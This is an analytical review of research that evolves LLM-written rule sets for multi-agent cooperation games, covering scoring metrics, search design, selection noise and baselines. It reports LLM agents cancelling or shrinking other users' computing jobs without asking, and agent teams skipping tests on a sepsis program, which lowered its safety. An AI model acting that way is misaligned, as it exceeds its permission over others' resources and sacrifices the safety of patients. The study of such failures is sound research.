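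Gallego uses ten agents, about 120 places where apples grow, and 1,000 steps. An apple returns 25 steps after an agent takes it, and a tagged agent also stays out for 25 steps. Because apples return on a timer, greedy agents can't exhaust the supply, and a good policy mainly has to keep agents from fighting or chasing the same apples. The timer also limits the harvest to about 120 / 25 = 4.8 apples per step.

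The game Cleanup comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Apples grow more slowly when the river has more waste in it. In the original five-player game, an agent that cleans the river loses only the time it could have spent picking apples. An agent can also give up one point to fine another agent 50 points, but the fined agent stays in the game.

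Gallego's version has ten agents, deducts a point for each use of the cleaning beam, and removes fined agents for 25 steps. These changes make cleaning less attractive and punishment harsher. As a result, a group can finish with a negative total, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

Gallego evaluates both games with four measures from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*:

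- Efficiency is the group's total reward per step.
- Equality is 1 − Σ|*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| / (2*N* Σ*Rᵢ*), where *Rᵢ* is agent *i*'s total reward, *N* is the number of agents, and the first sum covers every ordered pair. It equals 1 when all agents earn the same.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect rewards. Steady collection over 1,000 steps gives about 500.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step, so it reaches 10 when nobody in a group of ten is ever tagged.

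Suppose two groups of ten agents both earn a total of 2,000 points in Cleanup. In one group, every agent earns 200. In the other, eight agents pick apples and earn 275 each, while two do all the cleaning and lose 100 each. Both groups have an efficiency of 2, but equality is 1 in the first and 0.7 in the second. When a group's total is close to zero, the equality formula divides by a very small number and can give a value far below zero, so a large negative value doesn't reliably measure how unfair the outcome was.

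Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. In one of their experiments, agents gathered apples that grew back faster when other apples were nearby and never grew back once a patch was bare. The agents first learned to harvest so quickly that they stripped the orchard, and efficiency and sustainability collapsed. Both measures later recovered to slightly above their starting levels because the agents learned to tag each other, which kept enough of them out of the game for the apples to grow back. The fall in peace shows that the agents had not learned to share, which the total harvest alone would not reveal.

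The other measures can also mislead on their own. In Gallego's Gathering results, a simple learning program has the highest sustainability and the lowest efficiency, because it collects few apples at a steady rate. In Cleanup, a program that picks apples but never cleans achieves an equality of 0.61, higher than the average for any of the programs that language models wrote. Its agents collect only about ten apples each, on average around step 16, before the supply runs out.

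### What the games leave out

In all five games, the tested agents share one rulebook or program. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that agents can adapt to each other so well that they fail with anyone else. Their test suite therefore mixes the tested agents with unfamiliar ones, with the tested agents sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. It scores the tested agents by their own average reward, and the researchers suggest measuring the unfamiliar agents' rewards separately to see whether the tested agents harm them. A Stability Score for a group with one rulebook can't detect such harm, because the game includes no unfamiliar agents.

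The agents in these games also do not work for anyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) note in *Worse Together* that earlier studies of cooperation mostly score a game payoff instead of a result that a user would care about. In one of their settings, each agent runs computing jobs for a different researcher, and all the agents share one limited budget. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other researchers' jobs without asking, averaging between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session. Sessions in which this happened usually produced more total value than other sessions of the same scenario. An evolutionary search that rewarded only total value might well favour a rule telling agents to cancel or shrink others' jobs without asking.

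Costs can also be unevenly distributed when the group does better overall. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), mixed groups of people and AI agents had lower total costs than groups of only agents. But when agents made up about half the group or more, they had higher costs than the people. The paper recommends reporting costs for each type of participant alongside the average.

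Finally, the games have no goal outside the game that a team could fail while still being productive. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, because treating just the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445. Srinivasan and colleagues scored safety and cost separately, so they could see which goal the agents had sacrificed. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team of nine agents than for a single agent.

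Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in the team were less likely to test the finished program and more likely to dismiss problems outside their own part of the work. A productivity score based on completed parts would miss this failure, because every agent could finish its part without anyone checking whether the whole program was safe.

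## How does a language model search for better rules?

In a full search, Kumar and colleagues repeated the cycle of mutation and testing about 90 times in the grid-world. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the rules and played all six agents.

### One iteration

In this search, a constitution is a short piece of Python code that lists rules. Each rule has a name, guidance for the agents, a one-sentence summary and a priority number, where 1 is the highest. In the winning constitution, for example, the rule about depositing needed materials immediately is named "Deposit First" and has priority 1. The code format lets a program load the rules automatically, but the guidance is in ordinary English.

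The search starts from the adversarial constitution, with its three rules to sabotage, hoard and put one's own survival first. Kumar and colleagues wanted to check that evolution could escape from a bad starting point. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. The program chooses a parent from the constitutions it has stored. It takes one of the very best 30% of the time, makes a choice weighted towards high scores 60% of the time, and picks at random the other 10%.
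2. It sends the parent to the language model with some feedback and asks for a better version.
3. It plays the game twice with the new constitution and averages the two Stability Scores.
4. It stores the new constitution if there is a place for it.

The feedback consists of three numbers: the parent's score, its productivity and its conflict rate. A productivity of 31%, for example, doesn't show what the agents were doing wrong, so the model has to infer it. The prompt gives some hints by including questions about whether the rules are specific enough, whether the priority order is the best one, and whether agents are wasting turns.

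Kumar and colleagues say that the search had no explicit guidance toward cooperation, and the prompt they print contains none. But its questions pointed the model towards the three features they credit for the winning constitution's success: specific rules, a strict priority order and fewer turns wasted on messages. A different model wrote the one-shot baseline in a single attempt, from a prompt without these questions.

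The model probably received more than the printed prompt. The prompt doesn't describe the game, and the starting rules don't mention wood, stone, gems or the Overseer. The evolved rules refer to all of them, so the model must have had a description from somewhere else.

### Where the search keeps its constitutions

A search that keeps only its best candidate can get stuck, because the changes that lead to a better candidate may first make it worse. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe MAP-Elites, a method that keeps many different candidates. The user picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and other features of interest, such as its height and weight. The features define a grid, and each cell holds the fastest robot found so far with that height and weight.

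The basic version fills some cells with random designs. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the design there, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. The copy goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A tall, heavy robot therefore never competes with a short, light one. Mouret and Clune argue that this also helps find the best design overall, because a good design for one cell often comes from altering the design in a distant one.

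Kumar and colleagues use an 8 × 8 grid, with the number of rules on one axis and the Stability Score on the other. Mouret and Clune's features, by contrast, are separate from performance. Because the score is an axis in Kumar and colleagues' grid, a seven-rule constitution that scores 0.55 belongs in a different cell from one that scores 0.15 and can't displace it. Weak constitutions can therefore stay in the grid, and some of them may be useful starting points.

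But it doesn't preserve different strategies. If agents talk constantly under one seven-rule constitution and stay silent under another, but score about the same under both, the two constitutions compete for one cell and the search keeps only one of them. A grid with the share of messages as an axis would keep both.

Putting the score on an axis is not unusual. OpenEvolve's own page, *Open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve*, does the same in its example settings. The grid probably had little influence on this search because, with three populations of ten constitutions each, at least 34 of the 64 cells were always empty.

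### Islands and the cost of a search

Those three populations, called islands, evolve separately. Every five iterations, the best two constitutions on each island (20% of its population) migrate to another. The separation is meant to stop one early success from taking over the search, while migration lets a good rule spread.

Thirty iterations on three islands produce 90 new constitutions, and playing each one twice takes 180 games. Kumar and colleagues put the cost of a search at about $50 to $100, or 28 to 56 cents per game. Nearly all of that pays for playing the game. Each game has up to 180 agent-turns, so a full search needs up to 32,400 model calls for playing and only 90 for rewriting rules.

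This search is small for OpenEvolve. Its example settings use 1,000 iterations and a population of 500, and its advice for saving money is to start with 100 to 200 iterations.

### The recorded search

Kumar and colleagues ran five searches and published the main steps of the most successful one. "Social actions" are messages and gifts to other agents.

| Iteration | Island | Score | Productivity | Social actions | What was new |
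|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 2% | 7% | Adversarial starting rules |
| 1 | 0 | 0.104 | 9% | 44% | Cooperative gathering |
| 4 | 0 | 0.147 | 9% | 29% | No aggression |
| 11 | 0 | 0.254 | 31% | 33% | The same strategy, scaled up |
| 18 | 1 | 0.517 | 83% | 25% | Dynamic Targeting |
| 23 | 0 | 0.577 | 95% | 0.4% | Deposit First |

The scores suggest that conflict ended at iteration 4, although an appendix to the paper puts the end at iteration 1. A group with 9% productivity, two survivors and no conflict scores 0.145, almost exactly the result at iteration 4. The lower score at iteration 1 implies about two attacks or thefts per game.

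Once the agents stopped fighting, every further gain came from productivity. The largest came between iterations 11 and 18, when productivity rose from 31% to 83%. Kumar and colleagues associate this jump with Dynamic Targeting, a rule that sends agents towards whichever resource their team is furthest from completing. Deposit First, the rule they emphasise most, came with a gain of 0.060, less than a quarter of the gain associated with Dynamic Targeting.

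The record also complicates the paper's main explanation for the winner's success, that its agents hardly communicate. At iteration 18, the agents completed 83% of the work while still spending a quarter of their actions on messages and gifts. They nearly stopped communicating only as productivity rose by the last 12 percentage points.

These steps don't show precisely how much each rule contributed, because a mutation may rewrite several rules at once and the constitutions at iterations 18 and 23 came from different islands. Isolating the effect of Deposit First would require running the winning constitution without it, and the paper reports no such test.

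### Do islands help?

Kumar and colleagues compared searches with one island and searches with three:

| Search | Islands | Iterations | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.364 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 0.255 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 0.530 |

They conclude that several islands help a search to escape from poor solutions. The average score was higher with three islands (0.554) than with one (0.385), but five searches are too few to tell. There are ten ways to choose which two of the five scores belong to the three-island searches, and two of them give an average at least as high as the real one. If islands made no difference, a gap this large would therefore arise by chance one time in five. Even if the three-island searches had taken the top two places, the chance would have been one in ten, so no set of five scores could have settled the question.

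The three-island searches could also test more constitutions, since 30 iterations produce 90 candidates on three islands and only 30 on one. It is fairer to compare search 4 with the best of the three single-island searches, which together also tested 90. That search scored 0.536, only 0.041 lower than search 4.

It isn't clear whether migration contributed to the winner. The big jump at iteration 18 happened on island 1, and the winner appeared on island 0 at iteration 23. According to the main text, constitutions migrate to neighbouring islands, so the constitution behind the jump could have reached island 0 at iteration 20 and become the winner's ancestor. According to the appendix, they move to the next island in a ring. If that means the next in number, the constitution would have gone to island 2 first and reached island 0 only at iteration 25, after the winner had appeared.

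Search 5 raises a similar doubt. Kumar and colleagues set their searches to stop after ten iterations without improvement. If search 5 stopped at iteration 11 for that reason, it made its last substantial gain in the first iteration, before any constitution had migrated. But the stopping rule can't have worked the same way in every search, because search 3 found its best constitution at iteration 7 and still ran for all 30 iterations.

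Better evidence comes from mathematics. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) compared OpenEvolve's islands with a greedy search, which has no islands and always builds on the best program so far. They ran each search ten times on geometry problems such as circle packing. With 512 model calls each, the greedy search had the higher average in seven of eight combinations of model and problem.

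This result may not carry over to constitutions. A computer can score a circle packing exactly, but scores in a game are noisy, so a greedy search could use all its trials improving a constitution that scored well by chance. Xing and colleagues also used fairly small models.

Repeated searches by Xing and colleagues show how much a single search depends on luck. On one problem, where a score of 1 matches the best published solution, the scores of identical greedy searches with the same model had a standard deviation of about 0.23. Several got stuck early and never recovered. The researchers did better by dividing the same budget among ten separate searches and giving more calls to the promising ones. Using several islands may help for the same reason, by giving the search more than one chance to start well.

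### Searches and settings that failed

Search 3 ended in what Kumar and colleagues call a communication trap, in which agents spent 65% of their actions on messages and gifts and only 25% on productive work. Search 1 settled on hoarding, one of the three starting rules, so it may never have fully moved away from its starting point. The paper's appendix gives this search a score of 0.18, about half the 0.364 in the main comparison, and doesn't explain the difference.

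Two of the constitutions sound like reasonable advice for a team, and their problems only became clear when agents played the game. Under "Altruistic Helper", agents gave resources to each other instead of depositing them, and the group scored 0.22. Under "Strategic Communicator", they spent 60% of their turns on messages and scored 0.28. Under a third constitution, "Aggressive Defender", agents escalated into full conflict and scored 0.05.

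The search also depends on its settings. Temperature controls the randomness in a language model's word choices, and the main searches used 1.0. At 0.3 the search stagnated, presumably because the model kept proposing similar rules, and at 1.5 the model's rewrites destroyed good constitutions. Populations of five had too little variety, while 50 made the search too slow. An early attempt with five islands moved half of each population at every migration, and the islands soon converged on the same solution.

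Kumar and colleagues deserve credit for reporting these failures, which many papers leave out. But the failures mean they ran more searches than the five they compare, and they don't report how many, or how much testing went into choosing the final settings.

### Why the best score is too high

Every score in a search is partly luck, because the same constitution can score differently from one game to the next. Suppose a search plays each of ten equally good constitutions twice. In any game, each constitution scores either 0.25 or 0.35 with equal probability, so its true average is 0.30. Kumar and colleagues measured about this much variation for the HHH baseline.

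Each of the ten candidates has a one in four chance of scoring 0.35 both times, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The search will therefore almost always report a best score of 0.35, although it has found nothing better than 0.30. This error, called selection noise, comes from picking the highest of many uncertain scores, and it grows with the number of candidates.

Selection noise can also hide real progress. For example, an eleventh constitution might score either 0.27 or 0.37 in each game, for a true average of 0.32, the best of the group. Three times out of four, its two games average 0.32 or less, and it nearly always loses to a rival that averaged 0.35 by luck. Overall, the best constitution fails to win about seven times in ten.

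MAP-Elites is especially vulnerable to noisy scores, because a lucky candidate keeps its cell until another candidate beats its inflated score. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, reduce the problem by letting each cell hold several candidates. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) describes the more common remedy of testing every candidate several times before admitting it. Kumar and colleagues use a modest version of this remedy, running two games per constitution.

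The winning constitution's search score was somewhat too high. It averaged 0.577 in its two games during the search and 0.556 over ten games. Kumar and colleagues count the two search games among the ten, which leaves an average of about 0.551 for the eight new ones. But they also list 0.570 as the highest of the ten scores, which is impossible if two of the scores average 0.577. If all ten games were new, 0.556 is the fair estimate. Either way, the search score was too high by only 0.02 to 0.03, far less than the winner's lead over the hand-written constitutions. The margin between the constitutions at iterations 18 and 23 is less certain, because both scores come from the search and only the later constitution was played again.

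The error can be much larger. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) studied searches that design scaffolds, which are sequences of model calls, for answering competition mathematics questions. The winning scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy when tested on questions that weren't used in the search. A simple hand-designed method, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5%. The new questions were probably harder, but the winning scaffolds also did worse on the original questions when the researchers retested them.

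Gideoni and colleagues recommend testing every candidate briefly and then retesting the most promising ones. They estimate that retesting the top 20% requires about half as much evaluation as testing every candidate thoroughly. In the constitution search, ten extra games for each of the best nine candidates would have added 90 games to the original 180.

One simple way to check whether evolution helps is to ask the model for many independent solutions, without showing it any earlier attempts, then test them all and keep the best. On nine mathematical problems, this random sampling matched or beat an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve on four, with the same budget of $20 per problem. A slightly more elaborate version, which shows the model some earlier programs but doesn't favour the best ones, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

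Kumar and colleagues did not run this check. They compare the best of about 90 tested constitutions with a single untested one from Claude 4.5 Opus. The difference could come from building on earlier constitutions or from trying many and keeping the best. Asking GPT-OSS-120B for 90 independent constitutions and playing each one twice would distinguish between these explanations using about the same amount of compute.

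### What the follow-up changed

Niranjani and colleagues kept the same model, 30 iterations and three islands of ten, but started from a blank constitution. This gave evolution the same starting point as the agents who wrote their own rules by voting, and removed the risk of the search getting stuck on the adversarial rules.

They also gave the model much more information. The prompt for the public goods game explains the rules, lists the available actions and states the fitness formula with its weights. It also states that free-riding pays best for the individual, while full contribution is best for the group. Given that information, the search was almost certain to produce the top rule of the evolved constitution, which tells every player to contribute all ten tokens each round.

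After each test, the model received a log of up to 400 game events, recording in compact notation who did what in each round. A public goods game has at most 180 contributions, so the log could cover most or all of the game. The log could show, for example, which player had stopped contributing and how the others reacted. Research on evolving code has studied the value of such detailed feedback more directly.

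Niranjani and colleagues played only one game per candidate during the search to keep the running time manageable. A single game took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 hours. They also evaluated candidates in stages, which normally means that a candidate has to pass a quick test before it gets a longer one. Here the quick test checked only the candidate's structure and gave a fixed score of 0.31, just above the 0.30 needed to go on to a real game.

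The settings also list thresholds of 0.50 and 0.70, which no public goods constitution could reach because the highest possible score in that game is 0.475. The stages could therefore filter out malformed candidates but did not give promising ones the second test that Gideoni and colleagues recommend.

How much this matters depends on the game. In ten public goods games without a constitution, scores ranged from 0.310 to 0.371, while full contribution scores 0.475, so one game is enough to tell the two apart. In ten trading games without a constitution, scores ranged from 0.357 to 0.483. After only one trading game, a useless rule could easily look like an improvement by luck, and a useful rule could look harmful.

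Niranjani and colleagues note that firm rules for trading were hard to find through the search, which they attribute to the right move in bargaining depending on what the other trader privately wants. Noisy scores may also be a reason, and playing each candidate several times would help show which matters more.

The follow-up probably took its grid-world constitution from Kumar and colleagues' study rather than from the new search. It has the same seven rules as their winner, with the same names, the same order and nearly the same wording, and two searches from different starting points would be very unlikely to produce that match. The published search settings cover the public goods game, the trading game and a combined version, but not the grid-world alone. The two studies' grid-world results therefore most likely come from testing one evolved constitution twice, rather than two that evolved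 independently.

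## How much better did the evolved constitution do than hand-written ones?

In the 40-turn grid-world, the constitution that Kumar and colleagues evolved had an average Stability Score of 0.556, compared with 0.332 for one that a language model wrote in a single attempt and 0.249 for one that people wrote. The gap is much too wide to come from a few lucky games, but the reason the evolved rules won is less clear. The study also didn't include rules written by a person who knew the game and could test a few drafts, so we don't know whether the evolved rules would have beaten those.

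### The four constitutions

Each constitution played ten games, and all six agents in a game received the same rules. The weakest was the adversarial constitution of sabotage and hoarding that the search started from. Kumar and colleagues also used it to confirm that the game allows harmful behaviour and that the score penalises such behaviour, so beating this constitution is only weak evidence that another one is good.

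The only serious human-written baseline is the helpful, harmless and honest (HHH) one. Under "Be Helpful", agents should help their team by gathering and depositing, and by sharing resources or information. "Be Harmless" forbids attacks, theft and sabotage. Under "Be Honest", agents should communicate truthfully, including about where resources are. The three headings come from Anthropic's principles for AI assistants, and the text beneath them adds a few words about the game. The baseline doesn't mention the Overseer, the size of the projects or when to deposit.

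Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the one-shot baseline from a description of the game. The baseline's five rules tell agents to put gathering and depositing above all else, to share information through public and private messages, to avoid attacks and theft unless absolutely necessary, to outdo opponents by gathering more, and to adjust as the Overseer's next removal approaches.

The evolved constitution has seven rules, in order of priority:

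1. Deposit First: an agent carrying anything its team needs deposits it immediately, without moving or gathering that turn.
2. Survival Focus: an agent keeps its deposits above those of its lowest teammate, because the Overseer removes whoever has deposited least.
3. Gather & Deposit: an agent that carries nothing useful and stands on a needed resource gathers it. The Market team takes stone before gems.
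4. Dynamic Targeting: an agent moves towards the resource with the largest remaining shortfall, and picks a neighbouring square if a teammate is heading for the same one.
5. Share Resources: an agent with a surplus gives some to a nearby teammate.
6. Report Rich Cluster: an agent announces a square only if it holds at least two units of a needed resource.
7. Conflict Avoidance: an agent doesn't attack or steal unless someone has attacked it in the same turn.

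Rules 1, 3 and 4 form a loop of walking to a resource, gathering it and depositing it. Rule 2 mostly gives agents a reason to stay in that loop. Rule 4 offers less choice than its name suggests, since the Shelter team needs only wood and the Market team already has an instruction to take stone first.

The order of the rules discourages messages more strongly than rule 6 does. Wood and stone squares start with three to seven units, so nearly all of them count as rich. But rule 1 applies to an agent on such a square if it is carrying something its team needs, and rule 3 applies if it isn't, so agents that followed the order strictly would never reach rule 6. Kumar and colleagues print the messages from only one game under these rules. In that game, the agents made three broadcasts, all about the same stone square.

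### Where the points came from

Broken down into the three parts of the Stability Score, the averages are:

| Constitution | Projects completed | Productivity points | Survival points | Conflict points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 26% | 0.131 | 0 | −0.200 | 0.000 |
| HHH | 30% | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.249 |
| One-shot | 51% | 0.254 | 0.100 | −0.018 | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 0.456 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.556 |

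The evolved constitution's entire 0.307-point lead over HHH comes from productivity. The adversarial total would be negative if the score could fall below zero, and the one-shot points add up to slightly more than the printed average.

Kumar and colleagues report a 123% improvement over HHH and 67% over the one-shot rules. These percentages understate the difference in work done, because every peaceful group gets the same 0.1 for survival. The agents with evolved rules completed three times as much of the projects as the HHH agents did.

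Scores also varied much less under the evolved constitution, from 0.550 to 0.570. They ranged from 0.28 to 0.38 in one-shot games and from 0.15 to 0.35 in HHH games, where agents completed about 10% of the projects in the worst game and 50% in the best. The worst game under the evolved constitution scored 0.17 higher than the best game under any other constitution.

The study first appeared online on 31 January 2026 as *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Simulation* (Kumar, 2026). It later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, with "Coordination" replacing "Simulation" in the title. Kumar and colleagues report the same headline gains, 123% and 67%, in their lay summary for the conference.

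### One turn with a load of wood

Two published turns show how the rules affected a decision. In an HHH game, a Shelter agent carrying one unit of wood on turn 8 reasons that the honesty rule calls for sharing information and that broadcasting helps its teammates. It then announces where it found the wood and that it is on its way to deposit it. The announcement uses up its turn, so it still has the wood when the turn ends.

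In a game with the evolved rules, another Shelter agent is carrying one unit of wood on turn 5. It notes that its team needs wood, cites Deposit First as its top priority, and deposits it.

The HHH agent could probably have deposited its wood immediately too. The published list of actions doesn't require an agent to stand at the building site to deposit, although the prompt in the later 80-turn game does. The average delay between gathering and depositing was 1.1 turns under the evolved rules, which leaves almost no time for walking, and 3.2 turns under HHH.

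HHH agents spent 62.2% of their actions on messages and gifts, or about 112 of a game's 180 agent-turns. Agents with the evolved rules spent 0.9%, or fewer than two turns. A breakdown by game stage in the paper's appendix gives a lower HHH share of 42% to 45%, but that would still be nearly 80 turns.

### Do specific rules beat abstract ones?

One explanation Kumar and colleagues offer for the result is that specific rules work better than abstract ones. An agent has to work out what "be helpful" means in each situation, and may reach a different answer each time, whereas "deposit immediately" names an action. They also credit specificity for the steadier scores.

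The turn-8 agent fits this account, since it took a general rule about honesty as a reason to send an unnecessary message. But the HHH rules weren't vague about communication. The third rule requires agents to share accurate information about resource locations, which the agent did. The first rule is just as clear that helping means gathering and depositing.

The one-shot rules are a better test, because one of them is specific and seems to have done harm. It tells agents to share information through public and private messages, and they spent 54.7% of their actions on messages and gifts. Both constitutions that led to heavy messaging encourage agents to pass on information, while the evolved one tells them to avoid unnecessary broadcasts. The content of the rules may therefore explain more of the difference in behaviour than their precision does.

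Another proposed advantage of the evolved rules is that they are ranked by priority. Kumar and colleagues write that the HHH rules have equal weight, which leaves agents unsure which to follow. But in the full text in their appendix, the HHH rules are numbered from 1 to 3, like the others. If the agents saw those numbers, HHH had a clear order of priority and the turn-8 agent ignored it, following its third rule when its first would have had it deposit the wood.

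The maximum possible score of 0.6 could also explain the steadier scores, because a constitution that averages 0.556 has little room to vary upwards.

The larger problem is that the comparison changes many things at once. HHH has three general rules adapted from another purpose, while the evolved constitution has seven that were selected for their score in this game. Rules tuned this way would probably win even if their specificity made no difference. Kumar and colleagues didn't test specific rules written by a human expert. They also didn't make the small changes that could separate the explanations, such as adding "never send a message while carrying a needed resource" to HHH, or removing the limits on broadcasting from the evolved rules.

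They also left out a group with no constitution, so it isn't clear whether HHH helped or hindered its agents. Niranjani and colleagues included one in their 80-turn version of the grid-world. Agents without a constitution completed 62% of the projects on average, compared with 92% under essentially the same seven evolved rules. The Stability Score rose from 0.257 to 0.458. About a quarter of that gain came from an end to fighting, which had averaged 2.7 attacks or thefts per game, and the rest from higher productivity.

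This is good evidence that the evolved rules do more than undo the damage of a badly chosen baseline. It also suggests that the threefold advantage over HHH depends heavily on the choice of baseline, because the advantage over no rules is only about one and a half times. The two games differ too much for an exact comparison, and Niranjani and colleagues didn't run HHH in theirs. HHH might have achieved the quarter of the gain that came from peace, since agents following it never fought in the shorter game.

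### Does silence beat talk?

Kumar and colleagues' second explanation is that agents coordinate better when they hardly communicate. If everyone follows the same rules, an agent that sees a teammate carrying wood can expect the teammate to deposit it, so neither has to say anything. Kumar and colleagues call this implicit coordination and describe it as their most counter-intuitive finding.

A simpler reading is that messages were expensive, since each one used up a turn in the 40-turn game. The published action shares make it possible to check how much of the gain comes from the extra working turns alone:

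| Constitution | Productive actions | Messages and gifts | Projects completed | Completion per ten productive turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 24.8% | 62.2% | 30% | 6.7 points |
| One-shot | 36.7% | 54.7% | 51% | 7.7 points |
| Evolved | 84.1% | 0.9% | 91% | 6.0 points |

The last column assumes 180 agent-turns per game. Agents with the evolved rules spent 3.4 times as many turns on productive work as HHH agents and completed about three times as much. The extra productive turns could account for the whole gain. If the silent agents had also coordinated better, they should have completed more per productive turn, but they completed slightly less.

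Predictable behaviour may still have helped. Squares run out of resources as agents gather more, which makes later work harder and could hide an improvement in coordination. The same effect might explain why the one-shot agents, who still talked a lot, got the most out of each productive turn. Their messages may also have helped them find resources. The figures don't show which of these possibilities is right, but they don't support the idea that silence itself improved teamwork.

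The follow-up is more informative because messages there didn't take the place of other actions. In the trading game, a trader can send a message alongside its main action, and in the public goods game, every player has to contribute each round anyway. The constitutions that Niranjani and colleagues evolved for these games both require agents to broadcast every round. Players in the public goods game must announce that they will contribute ten tokens, and traders must list what they still need and what they have to spare.

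The search thus produced almost no messages where sending one used up a turn, and regular announcements where it didn't. That fits the simpler reading well, although it doesn't show that the announcements helped, since a short search can keep a rule that is harmless but useless. A promise to contribute adds little when every player already has a rule to contribute. The trading constitution averaged 0.438, barely more than the 0.429 that traders scored with no constitution.

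A direct test would be to run HHH, the one-shot rules and the evolved rules in the 40-turn game twice, once where sending a message uses a turn and once where it doesn't. If HHH caught up in the second version, the turns used for messages would explain its poor result.

### How fair was the one-shot baseline?

Kumar and colleagues treat the one-shot result as evidence that a capable model can't design good rules without a search. They write that Claude had full knowledge of the game and the objective, and this claim still appears in the abstract of the conference version.

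The published prompt doesn't support this. It describes the map, the teams, the actions and the Overseer, but it omits the formula for the Stability Score and doesn't ask Claude to maximise anything. Claude was told that the game has "no explicit winner", that the projects may or may not be completed, and that its rules should guide the agents' behaviour. Given those instructions, "compete honorably" is a sensible rule, even though honour adds nothing to the score. Similarly, when Claude allowed attacks in cases of absolute necessity, it had no way to know how much an occasional attack would lower the score.

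Claude's prompt limited agents to carrying one resource at a time, though the paper's appendix contradicts this. Under that limit, an agent can't gather a second item before depositing the first, so the most famous evolved rule, Deposit First, which forbids gathering while carrying something, would seem redundant. Kumar and colleagues list the rule's absence among the one-shot constitution's main weaknesses, but Claude was designing for a game in which the rule mattered less.

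Claude's first rule came fairly close anyway, since it puts gathering and depositing above all else. Its second rule, which promotes messages, was probably more damaging. Claude had no test games, while the search received scores from about 180. A single game would have shown agents talking for more than half of their turns, and Claude could have revised the rule. Claude was also limited to four to six rules, and the evolved constitution has seven.

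Kumar and colleagues go further and argue that one-shot design cannot find a strategy such as minimal communication, because such a strategy conflicts with common assumptions about teamwork. One attempt by one model can't establish that. People can write the rule down once they have seen the problem, as the prompt template for the 80-turn game shows.

### Stronger hand-designed rivals

The most obvious missing comparison is with an expert who can watch some games, revise the rules and try again, as the doctoral students in the robot-swarm comparison could. Such an expert might improve on both HHH and the evolved rules. For example, Deposit First makes an agent deposit after every unit it gathers, so five units take ten turns. If agents can carry any amount and deposit it all at once, an agent on a rich square could gather and deposit five units in six turns. It would have to deposit before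 the Overseer's next count, but that condition is easy to add.

A designer can also change the game so that cooperation pays. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this, called cooperation mechanisms. Six language models, told to maximise their own points, played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember what happened. Under reputation, partners change, but each player can see a new partner's record. Under mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance. Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

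The prisoner's dilemma shows how mediators and contracts work. In the version they used, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a mediator promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by also delegating and at most 1 by not delegating. A contract could instead make a lone defector pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator would then yield 1 instead of 3, and cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other player did.

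The average results, on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% the payoff if everyone cooperates, were:

| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners included | 23% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

People designed these mechanisms, but the models filled in some of the details. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game. One good proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because the two weakest models often failed to delegate.

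A contract would be a natural alternative to the evolved rules in the follow-up's public goods game. With all six players present, a player gains 7.5 tokens by withholding its ten. If a contract made it pay ten tokens for withholding, to be shared among the others, it would lose 2.5 and would do better to contribute. The payment would only move tokens between players, whereas punishment in that game destroys them. However, the game itself would have to enforce the payment, because a constitution in a prompt can't. Contracts would also help less in the grid-world, where HHH agents lost points mostly by wasting turns rather than by acting selfishly.

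*CoopEval* also gives a reason to test rules by trial. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain cooperation among rational players, but the actual results ranged from 23% to 80%. A designer who relied on theory alone could easily have chosen the worst of the four.

A third approach gives agents different responsibilities, whereas the grid-world constitutions all give every agent the same rules. Srinivasan and colleagues tried this with the sepsis task, in which a team of nine agents caught far fewer cases than a single agent. In one change, they named one of the eight programmers safety lead, with authority to alter any part of the program. In another, they had the project manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work.

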